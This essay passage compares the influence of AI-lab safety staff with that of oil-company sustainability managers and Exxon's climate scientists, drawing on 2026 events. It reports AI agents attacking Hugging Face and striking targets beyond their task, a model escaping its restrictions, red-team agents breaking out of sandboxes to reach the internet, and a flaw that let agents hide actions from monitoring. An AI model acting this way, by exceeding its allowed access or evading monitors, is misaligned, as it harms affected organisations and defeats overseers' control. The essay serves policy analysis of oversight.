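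Oil companies respond to quick harms too. In August 2006 BP shut part of Prudhoe Bay, an Alaskan oilfield, after finding badly corroded pipes and a small leak. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for more than four months, and BP set up a safety division with authority to intervene in technical work across the company. None of this gave BP's sustainability managers more power over its emissions. When a harm quickly affects the company, the people whose job is to prevent it gain influence, so staff who contain AI agents should have more influence than sustainability managers. Staff who worry about a single irreversible disaster can't expect to gain influence this way, because the company would have no chance to learn from it.

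Harms that happen quickly can still go unnoticed. In October 2026, Reuters reported in The Straits Times (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*) that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. OpenAI found these cases in a broad review that it began only after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Chief executives who call the danger grave

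AI executives warn publicly about the dangers of their product, which few oil executives have done. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, in a 38-page essay in January 2026, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. A safety researcher at Anthropic can quote her chief executive to a sceptical colleague, whereas the Australian insurance manager had to slip climate science into a sales course.

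In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted group and hit targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm might take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

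Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the access an employee has, as some banking regulators already do. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

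His argument depends on what developers would do with the time a slowdown gave them. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the problems that researchers need to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Safety staff are central to this plan because they would do most of the research. The argument also suits a company that spent those earlier years training models.

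One of Amodei's two reasons was an incident at a rival, and the essay appeared days after Coxon resigned. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outside pressure was also growing, and by August members of Congress were calling for new measures. The Office of Rep. Lieu posted an article about a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

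BP is one good precedent from the oil industry. Its chief executive, John Browne, acknowledged the danger of climate change in a 1997 speech at Stanford, when most of the industry still disputed it. The next year he promised to cut emissions from BP's own operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. BP's sustainability staff had his support, and the company met that target about eight years early and saved money doing it. Over the same period, mergers with other oil companies made BP a much bigger producer, and it sold more oil than before.

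A chief executive who accepts that AI is dangerous already has a reason to keep developing it. Amodei's is that holding back would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. Someone who wants to stop a training run can't win by proving that the technology is dangerous, because nobody senior disputes it. She has to show that the argument about rivals is wrong in this case, which is harder and depends on information about other companies.

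OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has a similar condition. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that developers should prove their safeguards before building systems further beyond human abilities, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI argued that such limits should apply to the whole industry, partly because its September pause had hurt it competitively. But governments have shown little interest. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

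Chief executives who speak frankly about the danger probably strengthen insiders somewhat, because they make it safe to raise the subject at work. Interviews with sustainability managers show how much that matters. BP's history suggests that such frankness has less effect on how much the company sells.

### Technical work that the company needs

Safety staff at AI developers increasingly run systems that training depends on, so their resignation could disrupt the company's core work. If an oil company's whole sustainability department resigned, the main difficulty would be preparing its annual report.

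In OpenAI's new monitoring system, for example, detectors inspect the model's internal activity with every token (a word or part of one) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The system pages the safety, security and research teams about any apparent breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot.

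OpenAI's rule resembles what oil companies call stop-work authority, which lets any worker on a rig halt a job that looks unsafe. American offshore rules require it. Workers have no such authority over emissions, so they can't stop drilling on the grounds that customers will burn the oil. Likewise, OpenAI's rule lets staff stop a model because it is misbehaving now, but not because it is too capable.

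Still, the rule makes staff departures matter more to the company. The previous section's safety researcher had little leverage because training would continue without her. If a company really does stop whatever its staff can't clear in half an hour, it needs skilled people on call, and losing them would disrupt its work. During the August pause, OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure systems ahead of other research. Two years earlier, by Leike's account, the company had left its Superalignment team struggling for computing power.

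OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, goes further and proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In aviation and nuclear power, such a document is called a safety case and sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI calls matching the quality of those industries' safety cases an aspiration, and for now it would presumably judge its own.

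OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August because staff had put the new safety and security requirements in place, so the better they worked, the sooner the pause ended. A pause for repairs should end this way, but it means that this kind of influence lasts only until safety staff finish the repairs.

AI may also take over much of the work of safety staff. Anthropic had Claude search for ways to correct alignment failures in models and reported encouraging results. The failures were narrower than those in real products, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If models take over this kind of work, a developer will need fewer people who might refuse to do it. Safety staff are therefore in a stronger position than sustainability managers for now, but their advantage could shrink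 within a few years.

### No second business to move into

An energy company can sell a different kind of energy. DONG Energy (Danish Oil and Natural Gas) sold its oil and gas fields in 2017, renamed itself Ørsted and concentrated on offshore wind. Most oil producers haven't followed, and BP and Shell backed away from their own attempts. But a sustainability manager can at least point to a working business that her company could grow as the old one shrinks.

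A safety researcher can't point to an established substitute for the developer's main product. Some critics, such as Remmelt, would like developers to make narrow tools for particular uses, but no leading developer earns most of its money that way. The nearest substitute would be to keep selling the present models without training better ones, but one company can't do that alone for long. If it lost 10% of its customers each month to rivals with newer models, it would have 28% left after a year.

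If every developer stopped training new models together, customers would have no better model to switch to, and selling the existing ones might be more profitable, since training is one of the largest costs. Members of the OPEC cartel similarly raise prices by agreeing to pump less oil. An agreement among competing AI companies to hold back new products would look much like a cartel, whatever the motive, which makes coordination legally awkward.

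In 2026, the companies kept selling throughout their pauses. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that the companies issuing the warnings were also raising money to build more.

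Anthropic has given up some sales. Amodei said it probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. By the end of November, it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But releases are easier to give up than training, because a developer can still use a model it doesn't release. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5 and which it had no plans to ship. An oil company gets almost nothing from oil it doesn't sell. On this point, AI safety staff are in a clearly weaker position than sustainability managers at a power company, and are no better off than those at an oil producer.

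### Promises that come due in months

AI staff are often still in the job when their promises fall due, whereas a chief sustainability officer who promised net zero by 2050 will probably have retired before anyone can tell whether the company kept the promise. For example, on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, the level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.

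Anthropic faces similar tests when it publishes its regular Risk Reports. The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not covered 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those filters were the main visible sign that Anthropic was keeping its promise on dangerous models. An oil company might not have disclosed a safeguard lapse of that length.

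Frequent tests strengthen insiders who want the company to keep its word, because they can point to a specific failure and its date. The tests also give the company more chances to change the rule. Researchers who want a rule weakened can describe in detail the burdens it has recently placed on them, while the danger it guards against may never have appeared. Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two and a half years after writing the policy, before any model had required a pause.

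METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, tested OpenAI's safeguards and on 22 October reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Sustainability managers often wait years for an outsider to examine a claim that closely. On balance, the shorter wait probably helps safety staff, at least where someone outside the company can see the results.

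### How little the pauses may have changed

Sceptics can reasonably argue that the events of 2026 were ordinary crisis management. The pauses were short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and each followed an incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, but within a month the company was preparing to release the model. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's pause in *Fortune* after it had ended, when the company was already explaining its new rules.

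No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If a lead is usually three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But if a company worked at twice its speed of a year earlier, as METR judged Anthropic to be doing, it could stop everything for six weeks and still do about 21 months of work at its old speed in a year. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so it probably lost less.

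Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed. But the rise is weak evidence of how they viewed the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

OpenAI's pauses seem to have been more than publicity, because they led to real repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the September pause, teams of OpenAI's own agents tried to break out of its research systems. They escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before restarting. The monitoring also continues after the pauses and takes a fifth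 more computing for every model monitored, which is more than a company would need to spend if it wanted only good publicity.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but he objects to its overall strategy. Anthropic races towards more capable AI so that its example will have influence, which pushes its rivals both to race and to copy its safety practices. He argues that this is not worthwhile if even the best practices are still far from adequate. He thinks a few weeks' pause would matter only as a sign that the company could stop for longer.

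Outsiders can't tell whether the companies would have paused without safety staff, or for how long. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of staff influence because it resulted from internal tests and delayed a planned launch. But OpenAI shelved it soon after another model had escaped its restrictions, when releasing a model known to stray beyond its limits would have been hard to defend.

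### Exxon's climate scientists

The oil industry's own climate scientists may resemble AI safety researchers more closely than sustainability managers do. From the late 1970s, Exxon employed scientists to study carbon dioxide and the climate. It equipped a supertanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and sea along its route, and its modellers published in scientific journals.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the warming projections in the company's internal documents and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003 with the warming that occurred. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade, roughly matching what happened, and they were about as accurate as those of independent academic and government modellers.

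Exxon's climate scientists were right, but they had little influence. The company cut back their research in the 1980s, as oil prices fell. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in Beijing that delaying government action by 20 years would make little difference to temperatures in the middle of the next century. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". The company denies that it misled the public.

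These scientists resemble the AI safety staff who forecast capabilities and test for dangerous ones. Both groups are technically strong, work close to the product and produce warnings that other people act on or ignore. Exxon's record suggests that better evidence of danger may not be enough, since its managers had excellent evidence and kept looking for oil.

The analogy is weak in two ways. AI developers publish much of what their safety staff find, including embarrassing results, and their chief executives repeat the warnings instead of disputing them. Forecasts of AI risk are also harder to test. Exxon's scientists could check a 1982 forecast against temperatures recorded by 2000, but a researcher who estimates a 5% chance of losing control of AI may never find out whether that estimate was sensible. Her managers can therefore discount it more easily, even if they share her general fears.

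The comparison with Exxon's scientists doesn't fit AI safety staff who build monitors or train models to respect limits, because those scientists had no way to change the oil. These staff are more like engineers who design blowout preventers, the heavy valves that seal an out-of-control well. Oil companies need such engineers and listen to them carefully after a disaster, but nobody expects the engineers to reduce oil sales.
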